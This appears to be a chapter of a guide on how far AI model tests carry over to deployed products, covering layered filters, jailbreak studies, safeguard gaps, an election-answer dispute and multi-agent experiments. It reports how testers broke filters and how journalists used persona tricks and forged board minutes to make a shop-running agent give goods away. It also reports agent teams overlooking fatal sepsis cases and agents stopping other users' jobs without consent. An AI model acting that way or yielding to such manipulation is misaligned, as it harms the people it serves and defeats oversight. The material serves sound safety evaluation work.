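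### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 95% of those that the model would have answered. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

On a route without the filter, 10% get through, which is twenty times as many.

The model and the filter often do not fail independently, because a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. If the model answers 10% of requests and the filter stops only half of those, 5% get through.

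A provider that tests the model and its filter separately could easily underestimate how many harmful requests get past both. Suppose the model would refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter blocks those same 900 plus 50 of the other 100. The model fails on 10% of the requests and the filter on 5%, so the provider might multiply the two rates and report that 0.5% get through. The true figure is 5%, because 50 requests get past both. To measure this, the provider has to run both layers on the same requests and count the ones that neither stops.

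Even the lower figure is less reassuring when attempts can be repeated. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give about the same chance.

Account monitoring can help by limiting the number of attempts. If the company suspends an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker who succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through before losing the account. Using twenty accounts would bring the chance back to 63%, so the value of the suspension rule depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, which a company that relies on the rule should also test.

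An attack on hospital software takes many steps, which can also favour the defender because the filter may get a chance to stop each one. If the filter has an independent 5% chance of catching each step, only about 8% of 50-step attacks would finish without interruption. But this helps only if the individual steps look suspicious. In the hospital scenario, the criminals present their work as debugging and divide it among accounts, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time may detect nothing worth blocking.

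### How well filters withstand attack

Results from 2025 show that filters can make misuse much harder, but that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a separate exercise, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets answers to most forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic later opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got through all eight levels.

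In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of layered filters that reduced the success rate of existing attacks to zero on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. An attack designed against the whole pipeline then succeeded 71% of the time. The pipeline was a research prototype, so the figure doesn't apply to any particular commercial product. It is still strong evidence that testers should adapt their attacks to the complete set of safeguards, as Appendix 3.3's reference to adversarial pressure suggests.

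The UK's AISI instead measured the effort needed to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. This measure is useful because the company can compare it with a scenario. Seven hours is not much for a group with five days. The criminals in the hospital scenario may lack the expertise to find a jailbreak, but they wouldn't need it if somebody published a method that worked.

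A model tested alone can perform better or worse than the deployed product. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time, respectively, in simulated conversations imitating influence operations. It added that the deployed models also run with extra monitoring and a system prompt. These safeguards may stop many of the remaining failures, but measuring how many would require testing the models and safeguards together.

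Filters also change after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules on allowed content and retrained a filter that had been blocking too many harmless requests. Anthropic verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The change was reasonable, since blocking ordinary biology hinders legitimate work. But checking that a filter still recognises harmful content is a weaker test than having people try to disguise that content, so the company in the example should repeat its adversarial tests after such a change.

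Usage monitoring is harder to score than a filter because the provider learns only about the misuse it detects. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. They show that monitoring finds real attackers, but that those attackers got some use out of the models first. To estimate how many attackers monitoring misses, a provider could have testers act out known patterns of misuse from ordinary accounts and record how many it detects and how quickly.

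### When a safeguard is missing from one route

Testing a filter's accuracy doesn't show whether the filter is running everywhere it should be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. That figure counts all exchanges, not just dangerous requests, so it doesn't measure harm.

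A simple precaution would be to design the filter to block a particular harmless request, then send that request through every route each day. If the model answers, the filter is off on that route. This wouldn't measure how robust the filter is, but it would shorten a gap of eleven months to about a day. It requires a complete list of routes, including those for contractors, outside testers and the company's own staff, which are easy to forget because no customer uses them.

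Some of these routes have weaker safeguards on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some outside organisations test models before release with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has asked them to commit to best practices. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. The company in the example should therefore check which safeguards are running on its in-house coding agent rather than assume that staff have the same ones as subscribers.

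Outsiders usually learn of such gaps only if the provider discloses them. thezvi (2026), in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. Signatories have less discretion over what they tell the AI Office. Their Model Report must describe all safety mitigations and their limitations, although it won't include limitations the company hasn't discovered.

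### The dispute over voting information

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish whether an interface made a difference. The example isn't one of systemic risk, because although a wrong polling date can keep someone from voting, a model doesn't need the most advanced capabilities to give one.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers used the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches as prompts. The interim results, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

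In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers were outdated or wrong one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The services refused, returned an error or gave an empty reply to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

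Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive on the developer interface (API). The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* had already found that chatbots and APIs using the same model can give quite different answers, because companies add safeguards to their branded chatbots. The organisers of a January 2024 election test acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the developer interfaces they used don't always give the same answers as the web versions.

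Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, has several features that could matter here. Its system prompt contains instructions on political neutrality, and a banner directs people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude can also search the web when search is enabled. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 election prompts, Opus 4.7 started a search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Without search, a model relies on training data that may predate the current rules, so it could give the kind of outdated answer that the nonprofit found.

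But these features aren't all relevant to the same claim. Instructions about neutrality won't correct a wrong registration deadline. A banner may stop voters from relying on a wrong answer, so it could reduce the share of misled voters without changing the share of wrong answers. The search figures show how often the model looked for current information, not how often it then answered correctly.

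Anthropic can show that safeguards "may have been inactive" just by identifying ones that the API route lacked. But to show that their absence caused the errors, it would have to put the same questions to the same model version with and without them, and find substantially fewer errors with them. It would also need to show that they are switched on for ordinary users of the app.

The nonprofit's reply needs a different kind of evidence. "Comparable" could mean that both interfaces gave the same wrong answers, or only that their error rates were similar. The researchers would need to publish the number of questions asked on each interface, the model versions and settings, and the difference in error rates with its margin of uncertainty. With 100 separate questions on each interface and about a third of answers wrong on both, that margin is about 13 percentage points either way, so the test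 might not detect it if the app were really ten points more accurate. With 1,000 questions each, the margin falls to about 4 points. Asking the same questions on both interfaces would usually narrow it further.

The test dates also matter. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and identification by state later that month. If the researchers used the API early in October and the app at the end, they could have mistaken an improvement over time for a difference between interfaces, or missed a real difference because the product had changed.

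The app deserves particular attention because many voters use it. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a sample week before mid-October were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. An error rate measured through the API doesn't by itself show what those people read.

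A joint test could settle most of the dispute. The two parties could put the same questions on the same day to the API alone, the API with the app's system prompt and search added, and the app itself, and have the answers scored by people who don't know the source of each one. If errors fell sharply once the prompt and search were added, Anthropic's explanation of the API results would be largely right. If the app still gave wrong answers a third of the time, the nonprofit's warning to voters would still be justified, regardless of what the API lacked.

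## What model tests can show about a deployed product

The voting dispute was about an error rate, and error rates are among the hardest results to carry over from a test to a product. Other claims carry over more easily. The company in the example might want to make any of these claims about its coding agent:

| Claim | Premise linking the test to the product | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
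| Capability ceiling: "The agent can't write a working exploit for the hospital software" | The testers gave the model at least as much help as any user or developer will | Someone adds better tools, more compute or a second model |
| Propensity: "The agent doesn't delete files without permission" | The test matched the product in everything that affects this behaviour | The product has different instructions, tools, users or fellow agents |
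| Frequency: "Fewer than one session in 1,000 does harm" | The company knows the failure rate in each context of use and how common each context is | People use the agent in untested ways or in a different mix |

Every premise in the table is partly about the product, so the company can't establish any of them just by testing the model more.

### Capability ceilings

If a model fails a task with good tools, no refusals and a large token budget, it will probably also fail under less favorable conditions. One good test can therefore cover thousands of products the company has never seen. For example, if the version trained not to refuse can't write an exploit with a command line and five days of compute, the company can be fairly confident that the outside firm's support agent can't either. Mougan and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they recommend screening tests that use few resources.

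Model tests support inferences about a deployed product in only one direction. A success in a test without safeguards doesn't show that a paying subscriber could repeat it, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models illustrated.

The ceiling also holds only until somebody gives the model more help than the testers did. That can happen quickly, as it did in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. The agent lost money. It sold tungsten cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In its report on this first phase, Anthropic attributed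 many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent customer-management software, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the models and the tools changed together, the experiment doesn't show that better tools alone would have made Sonnet 3.7 profitable. But Anthropic said one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Any API customer could add such a requirement without changing the model's weights.

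Adding a second model can also make a product more capable than tests of one model alone would show. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jones and colleagues in which adversaries combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. It also cites a study in which teams of agents exploited real, previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

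Combining models can make an attack much more likely to succeed, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has two stages, finding a flaw and writing the extortion software. The coding agent completes the first stage 40% of the time, because the work looks like debugging, but always refuses the second. A model that anyone can download completes the first stage 1% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Alone, the coding agent never succeeds and the downloaded model succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. A group that uses the coding agent for the first stage and the downloaded model for the second succeeds in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of attempts. Since the criminals in the hospital scenario could download such a model, the company's testers should have one too.

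Extra tools can also sometimes make a model perform worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which every patient had their own agent. With Claude Opus 5, the agents handled 81.0% of urgent patients successfully when they could communicate only through the calendar and shared notes, but only 69.5% when they could also message one another. The company should therefore test a set-up with few tools as well as the one with the most, and base the ceiling on the higher score.

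### Propensities

A model with more tools can usually do more, but no test set-up is sure to show a propensity, such as a tendency to delete files, at its highest. A propensity test result therefore applies only to products that resemble the test in the ways that affect that tendency, and the company may not know which ways those are.

Emmerson and colleagues created simulated deployments for their Systemic Risk Index, and the results provide some evidence of how much the setting matters. Eight of the 18 models had higher safety scores in the simulated deployments than on reworded benchmark questions, and ten had lower scores. The changes ranged from a gain of 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to a loss of 18.2 points for Mistral Medium 3.5.

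The simulated deployments reversed some rankings. Qwen 3.7 Flash was slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on the reworded questions, with 80.3 points against 79.3, but in the deployments it scored 64.3 against 88.1. A human checker judged that one in eight of the sampled scenarios no longer tested the original harm, so the exact figures are uncertain. But this can't easily explain the reversal, because both models faced the same scenarios. A firm that chose between these two models using plain questions might well have picked the less safe one for its product.

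*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly concludes that safety scores from direct API use do not transfer to scaffolded deployments, in which other software surrounds the model. One type of scaffold, called map-reduce, cuts a task into pieces, has the model process each piece and merges the results. The study gives map-reduce a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine, of 14. That is one extra bad outcome for every 14 cases, or a rise of about 7 percentage points. The study classes map-reduce as destroying the structure of the test questions, so part of the rise may come from damaged questions rather than worse behaviour. It advises people who design scaffolds to evaluate the intended model, prompt and scaffold together.

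### The shop at the newspaper

Users are part of the setting too. Anthropic's staff had tried for months to trick the shop-running agent, and Anthropic noticed that their efforts were slowing down. So in November 2025 it let Wall Street Journal journalists try, in what it called an adversarial environment that it didn't control.

The Wall Street Journal began with the first version of the agent, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. It reported that the agent followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. The newspaper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced that everything was free for a day. Another invented a company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and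 a live fish, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic installed the improved version, with Sonnet 4.5 and a second agent acting as chief executive. It refused discounts for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and fake board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making sales. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

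*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, attributes the $1,000 loss, the PlayStation and the fish to the improved system and contrasts them with its better performance in Anthropic's offices. By the reporter's account, all three happened under the older version, which had also lost money at Anthropic, so the contrast is weaker than the paper suggests. The remaining contrast is still worrying, because an agent that had become mostly profitable among Anthropic's staff gave everything away when outsiders tried a new trick.

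The experiment can't show how much of this came from the change of users. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may also have lost track of its instructions because its conversation history had grown so long. The model also had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers ordinary users, so the result doesn't predict how a commercial product would perform.

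The trial in Anthropic's offices also shows how a narrow measure can hide a propensity. After the chief executive arrived, the agent gave about 80% fewer discounts, but it gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, which Anthropic points out gave up the entire revenue rather than part of it. Counting only discounts would have suggested that the agent had become much less eager to please. The outside firm could make the same mistake if it counted only how often its support agent broke the refund limit, and not how often the agent gave customers money in other ways.

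### From one agent to a team

A model can also behave differently when it works with copies of itself. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal.

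The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide whether to exceed the cost limit or miss more than 5% of cases.

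With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task, building a news recommender, involved a trade-off between getting more views and limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between a single agent and a team, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An evaluator who ran only this task would have expected teams of Mythos Preview to be nearly as safe as a single agent.

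The experiment covers only Anthropic's models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. It also uses impossible goals, which make a shift in priorities easy to see, so teams with ordinary assignments might differ less from single agents. Even so, a 59-point difference between two arrangements of the same weights is strong evidence that a test of one agent does not reliably predict a team's behaviour.

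Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis job, members of a team ran the finished program on real data less often than a single agent did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis across the models, accounting for these behaviours reduced the difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. But the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to find lapses in runs with bad results. The behaviours also explained the recommender results much less well.

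The interventions are better evidence because they changed the teams directly. The sepsis teams returned to the level of a single agent when the manager wrote a safety specification and appointed one programmer as safety lead. Group chats and peer review did not reliably have this effect. If the company's coding agent can divide work among several copies, the company should test that feature separately, and it may find that it can fix problems by changing how the copies share the work.

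### Failure rates and the mix of uses

Even when a company knows how its model behaves in each context, it can get the overall failure rate badly wrong. A product's failure rate is the sum, over all contexts, of each context's share of use multiplied by the failure rate in that context:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is a context's share of use, r is the failure rate there, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of chats and 2% of agent tasks:

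| | Chat | Agent tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in the test | 80% | 20% | 0.48% |
| Mix in the product | 10% | 90% | 1.81% |

The product's failure rate is almost four times the rate in the test, although the model behaves the same way in both. If the company knows the product's mix, it can estimate the product's failure rate more accurately by reweighting the test results. It has the logs to do this for its own chat app and coding agent, but not for the support agent.

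Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty of small samples. If the company ran 1,000 tests in the 80/20 mix, only 200 of them were agent tasks, and a 2% failure rate means four failures. The true rate for agent tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the product's overall rate between about 0.5% and 4.5%. If the company had instead run 900 agent tasks out of 1,000 and again found that 2% failed, the plausible range for those tasks would have been about 1.2% to 3.1%. These ranges allow only for chance, not for the possibility that the model recognised the tests.

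The contexts also have to be narrow enough that each one's failure rate is similar in the tests and in the product. Suppose the "agent tasks" in the tests were three-quarters short jobs, which failed 0.5% of the time, and one-quarter long jobs, which failed 6.5% of the time, for the overall 2% in the table. If the product's agent tasks are all long, its true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 6.5% = 5.86%. Reweighting with the 2% figure would give 1.81%, about a third of the true rate.

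Reweighting cannot account for a context that nobody tested. Suppose 10% of the product's use is chat, 85% is ordinary agent work and 5% is unattended overnight work, which is new and untested. The tested contexts contribute 1.71 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The overnight failure rate could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 1.71% and 6.71%. The company might assume that overnight work fails as often as ordinary agent work, but that would be a guess about the context it knows least about.

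An average over ordinary use is the wrong measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. Emmerson and colleagues found that safety scores dropped by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst results, and the size of the drop varied widely even among models with similar averages. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all averaged just over 72, but Gemma and Qwen fell to about 50 and Llama fell to 36. A firm worried about accidental failures could reasonably treat the three models as similar, but someone looking for a wording that gets an unsafe response would have a much easier time with Llama.

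### When agents affect one another

The formula assumes that a failure rate doesn't depend on what other agents are doing. This is reasonable for separate chats but not for agents that share a calendar, a budget or a codebase. Paliskara and colleagues tested five models in 77 such scenarios. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent to a single coordinating agent that served every user. The users wanted different things and couldn't all have them, though the agents weren't hostile to one another.

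The results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with agents that could communicate, were as follows:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight AI budget for researchers | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
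| Clinic calendar, with patients' details arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% / 59.6% | 70.2% / 44.8% |

In another environment, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Small changes in the situation had large effects. In the clinic, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol were 4 points behind the coordinator when each patient gave all the relevant details in one call, but almost 36 points behind when the details arrived over several calls. In the budget scenarios, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted when there were four of them, but only 10% did when there were sixteen. A provider that tested a support agent with one simulated customer at a time would miss both effects.

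In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones.

Three simple instructions to the clinic's agents, including a rule against offering urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The success rate with the coordinator was 84.3%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group-booking episodes unchanged, Opus 5 honoured the user's request in 45.5% of the reruns. This rose to 73.1% when the platform stopped agents from checking out before they had read their messages. These remedies are up to whoever runs the clinic or the booking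 site, not the model's provider.

The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because the coordinator saw every user's request at once, which rival companies or private individuals might never allow. It still shows that capable agents can produce poor results together on tasks that a single agent handles fairly well. Similarly, in a traffic experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given a shared warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left all of them worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The study recommends testing whole populations of agents, because each agent's choice can seem plausible even when the collective outcome is poor.

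### Is safety a property of the model?

People who study AI risk disagree about whether evaluators should assess models at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered without a specified context. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a harmful web page that the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

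The same problem arises when someone asks general laboratory questions while working towards a biological weapon, or asks for accurate news summaries and later adds misleading context. Better training can't solve it, because the attacker withholds the fact that makes the request harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, at the points where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites already work this way.

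Gardhouse and colleagues apply a similar argument to the AI Act, which ranks systems by intended use and models by capability. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change after release. If a firm gives an existing agent access to its bank account, the risk may rise sharply without any new duties applying. Such changes can come quickly. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

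Gardhouse and colleagues would rather regulate the environments in which agents operate, partly through contract law, tort law and financial regulation. They also discuss laws in California and New York that base the heavier duties on the developer's size and other characteristics. These laws avoid the problem of classifying models but can miss a small firm with a highly capable agent.

The opposing view is that some risks are best found and reduced upstream, before a model reaches any product. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, safety engineers have usually assessed a system in the setting where people will use it, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will face. Work on the most advanced AI models, they say, typically considers dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or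 explain how to make a bomb.

There are practical reasons for the provider to look for those dangers once, in the model itself. Only the provider can readily examine the model's internal activations, its training data and the version without safeguards, so the outside firm has little chance of discovering a hidden ability. Few people know both how to write exploits and how to test models. If 5,000 downstream firms each spent the 20 business days that the Code of Practice gives as an example for one evaluation, they would use 100,000 days in total, and most would repeat the same work with less access. Some threats also never pass through a downstream firm. The criminals in the hospital scenario subscribe to the provider's own agent, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without using any product.

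Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that it is more reliable to prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content at the model level than to ask every agent developer for overlapping safeguards. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

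### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in testing models. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also want testers to find out what attackers can do with the best models so that defenders have early warning, which amounts to measuring capability ceilings. And they favour monitoring users' requests for signs of misuse, a defence that only a model's host can provide.

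The main disagreement is over how to respond to an alarming capability test. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the result mainly to prepare defences outside the model, because the answer to whether someone can misuse a model "is always yes". Someone who favours upstream assessment would also use it to decide whether to restrict the model or hold it back. Using the result this way makes sense only if models differ enough in the danger they add.

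In cyber offence, differences between models now affect risk, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors in the UK AI Security Institute's network test showed. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis which found that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That may have been right about the models of the time, but an assessor who looked only at the surrounding defences would have missed a very large change in model capabilities since then.

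The phishing argument is also weaker for exploits, because an exploit is dangerous in itself, whereas a phishing email is harmless without its link. The argument still partly applies, since a hospital's own security testers might ask for the same exploit and the model can't verify who is asking. But account checks and vetted access can help with that, and both are upstream measures even though they aren't part of the model's weights.

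The evidence on accidents suggests that risk depends heavily on the context in which a model is used. The single agents and the teams that wrote the sepsis programs used the same weights, as did the clinic before and after the three new instructions. No test of a single agent could have predicted those results, and they could be improved without retraining the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the importance of context mainly in misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to most other failures, though they note that others have made the same point about accidents. The experiments suggest almost the reverse, that context matters most for accidents, while the model's own capability is a large part of the danger in serious cyber misuse.

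The Systemic Risk Index also suggests that a deployed product's safety depends on both the model and the setting. In the simulated deployments, the safest of the 18 models scored 93 points and the least safe scored 38, so the choice of model made a very large difference. But moving from plain questions to deployments raised some models' scores and lowered others', so no fixed correction could have converted one set of scores into the other.

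For the company, this means doing the hospital assessment itself, with the strongest set-up it can build, because nobody downstream can do it. It can test only a generic version of the support agent for refund errors, because the outside firm has the real instructions, customers and refund function. Assessing whole systems is also harder to standardise. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating the whole deployable system, including prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails, but describes testing the method across deployment contexts as an essential next step.

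The company could still make the outside firm's job easier by publishing the failure rate and test set-up for each context instead of a single average. The firm could then weight each rate by the share of its own use in that context. The firm would have to measure the rate for refunds itself, preferably with many customers writing in at once.

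## Deciding whether to release and writing the Model Report

Suppose the company has finished its tests. The version trained not to refuse wrote a working exploit for the hospital software in 40% of attempts. Ten outside testers each spent five days trying to get such an exploit from the version of the coding agent that subscribers will use, and all failed. A generic support agent obeyed a few malicious emails. The company now has to estimate the risk from these results, decide whether it is acceptable, and defend its decision to the AI Office.

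### Estimating the risk

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues allow figures, words or both. An estimate can be a single label such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs a label for probability with one for impact, or a matrix with ranges in per cent and euros.

For the hospital scenario, the company can build on its risk model, in which a criminal group succeeds 1% of the time without the agent and 20% of the time with an agent that never refuses. Suppose 30 such groups try each year, and the safeguards stop nine in ten of them from getting useful help, which leaves those groups with their original 1% chance. The average success rate is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

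| | Chance that one group succeeds | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1% | 0.3 |
| Agent with safeguards | 2.9% | 0.87 |
| Agent without safeguards | 20% | 6 |

If the company also assumes each attack would do €20 million to €100 million of damage, it has a numerical estimate. But the figure of 30 groups is a guess, and an easy-to-use agent might attract groups that would never have tried without it. The test scores are also a weak basis for the other figures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) warns that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm.

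A verbal rating avoids false precision but can hide the most useful comparison. "Likely, high impact" could describe both the second and third rows, although the third has about seven times as many attacks. The company would do better to give ranges and list its guesses so that the AI Office can substitute its own.

### What a risk tier measures

The chapter sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each provider writes its own acceptance criteria into its Safety and Security Framework and justifies them. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk that the provider defines by what a model can do. The provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics to the definition. It must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.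 For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion, but only if tiers are unsuitable.

In METR's example for cyber offence, a model reaches the tier when, with its capabilities fully elicited, it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help, monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR cautions that these safeguards may not be enough.

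A tier like this is useful because the company can test for it before knowing which products will use the model, and the AI Office can compare the result with another provider's. The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are harder to check from outside. A model reaches the second of the framework's three cyber tiers if it gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. The coding agent in the example would probably reach this tier. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but it leaves those scores out of the public document.

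The disadvantage of capability tiers is that they don't distinguish between products. The coding agent and the support agent share a tier because they run on the same weights, although one can spend five days attacking a program and the other answers emails. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk for deployment, on the grounds that the model shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm. That inference is sound for exploits, which take skill to write, but weaker for ten thousand support agents that obey the same malicious email, since obeying takes little skill.

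The test set-up can reflect some details of the product. Google tries to use scaffolding and inference compute that reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model, and OpenAI's top cyber tier refers to a "tool-augmented model". The company could also let the tier determine how much evidence it needs, then use facts about deployment to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For example, once a model reaches the eight-hour tier, the company might decide to release the coding agent only if it expects the agent to add no more than one successful attack on a hospital per year. That limit is invented, and some people would find it far too generous, but stating a limit would let them see what they disagree with.

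Capability tiers suit loss of control less well than they suit other risks, because the danger also depends on what a model tends to do. At OpenAI's second tier for this risk, a model can reliably evade detection, but the tier does not specify whether it tries to. Google has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, and can accept the risk of a model at that level if it judges that the model very probably lacks the propensities needed for significant harm. Considering propensities is sensible, but it relies on tests whose results are hard to apply to products.

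OpenAI may already have difficulty meeting the rule that one tier must remain unreached. Its top cyber tier closely matches its "Critical" cyber rating. The UK AI Security Institute's December tests supported that rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If both models are in the top tier, the framework OpenAI published in May has no higher tier. OpenAI would need to add a fourth, unless the unredacted version it gives the AI Office already contains one.

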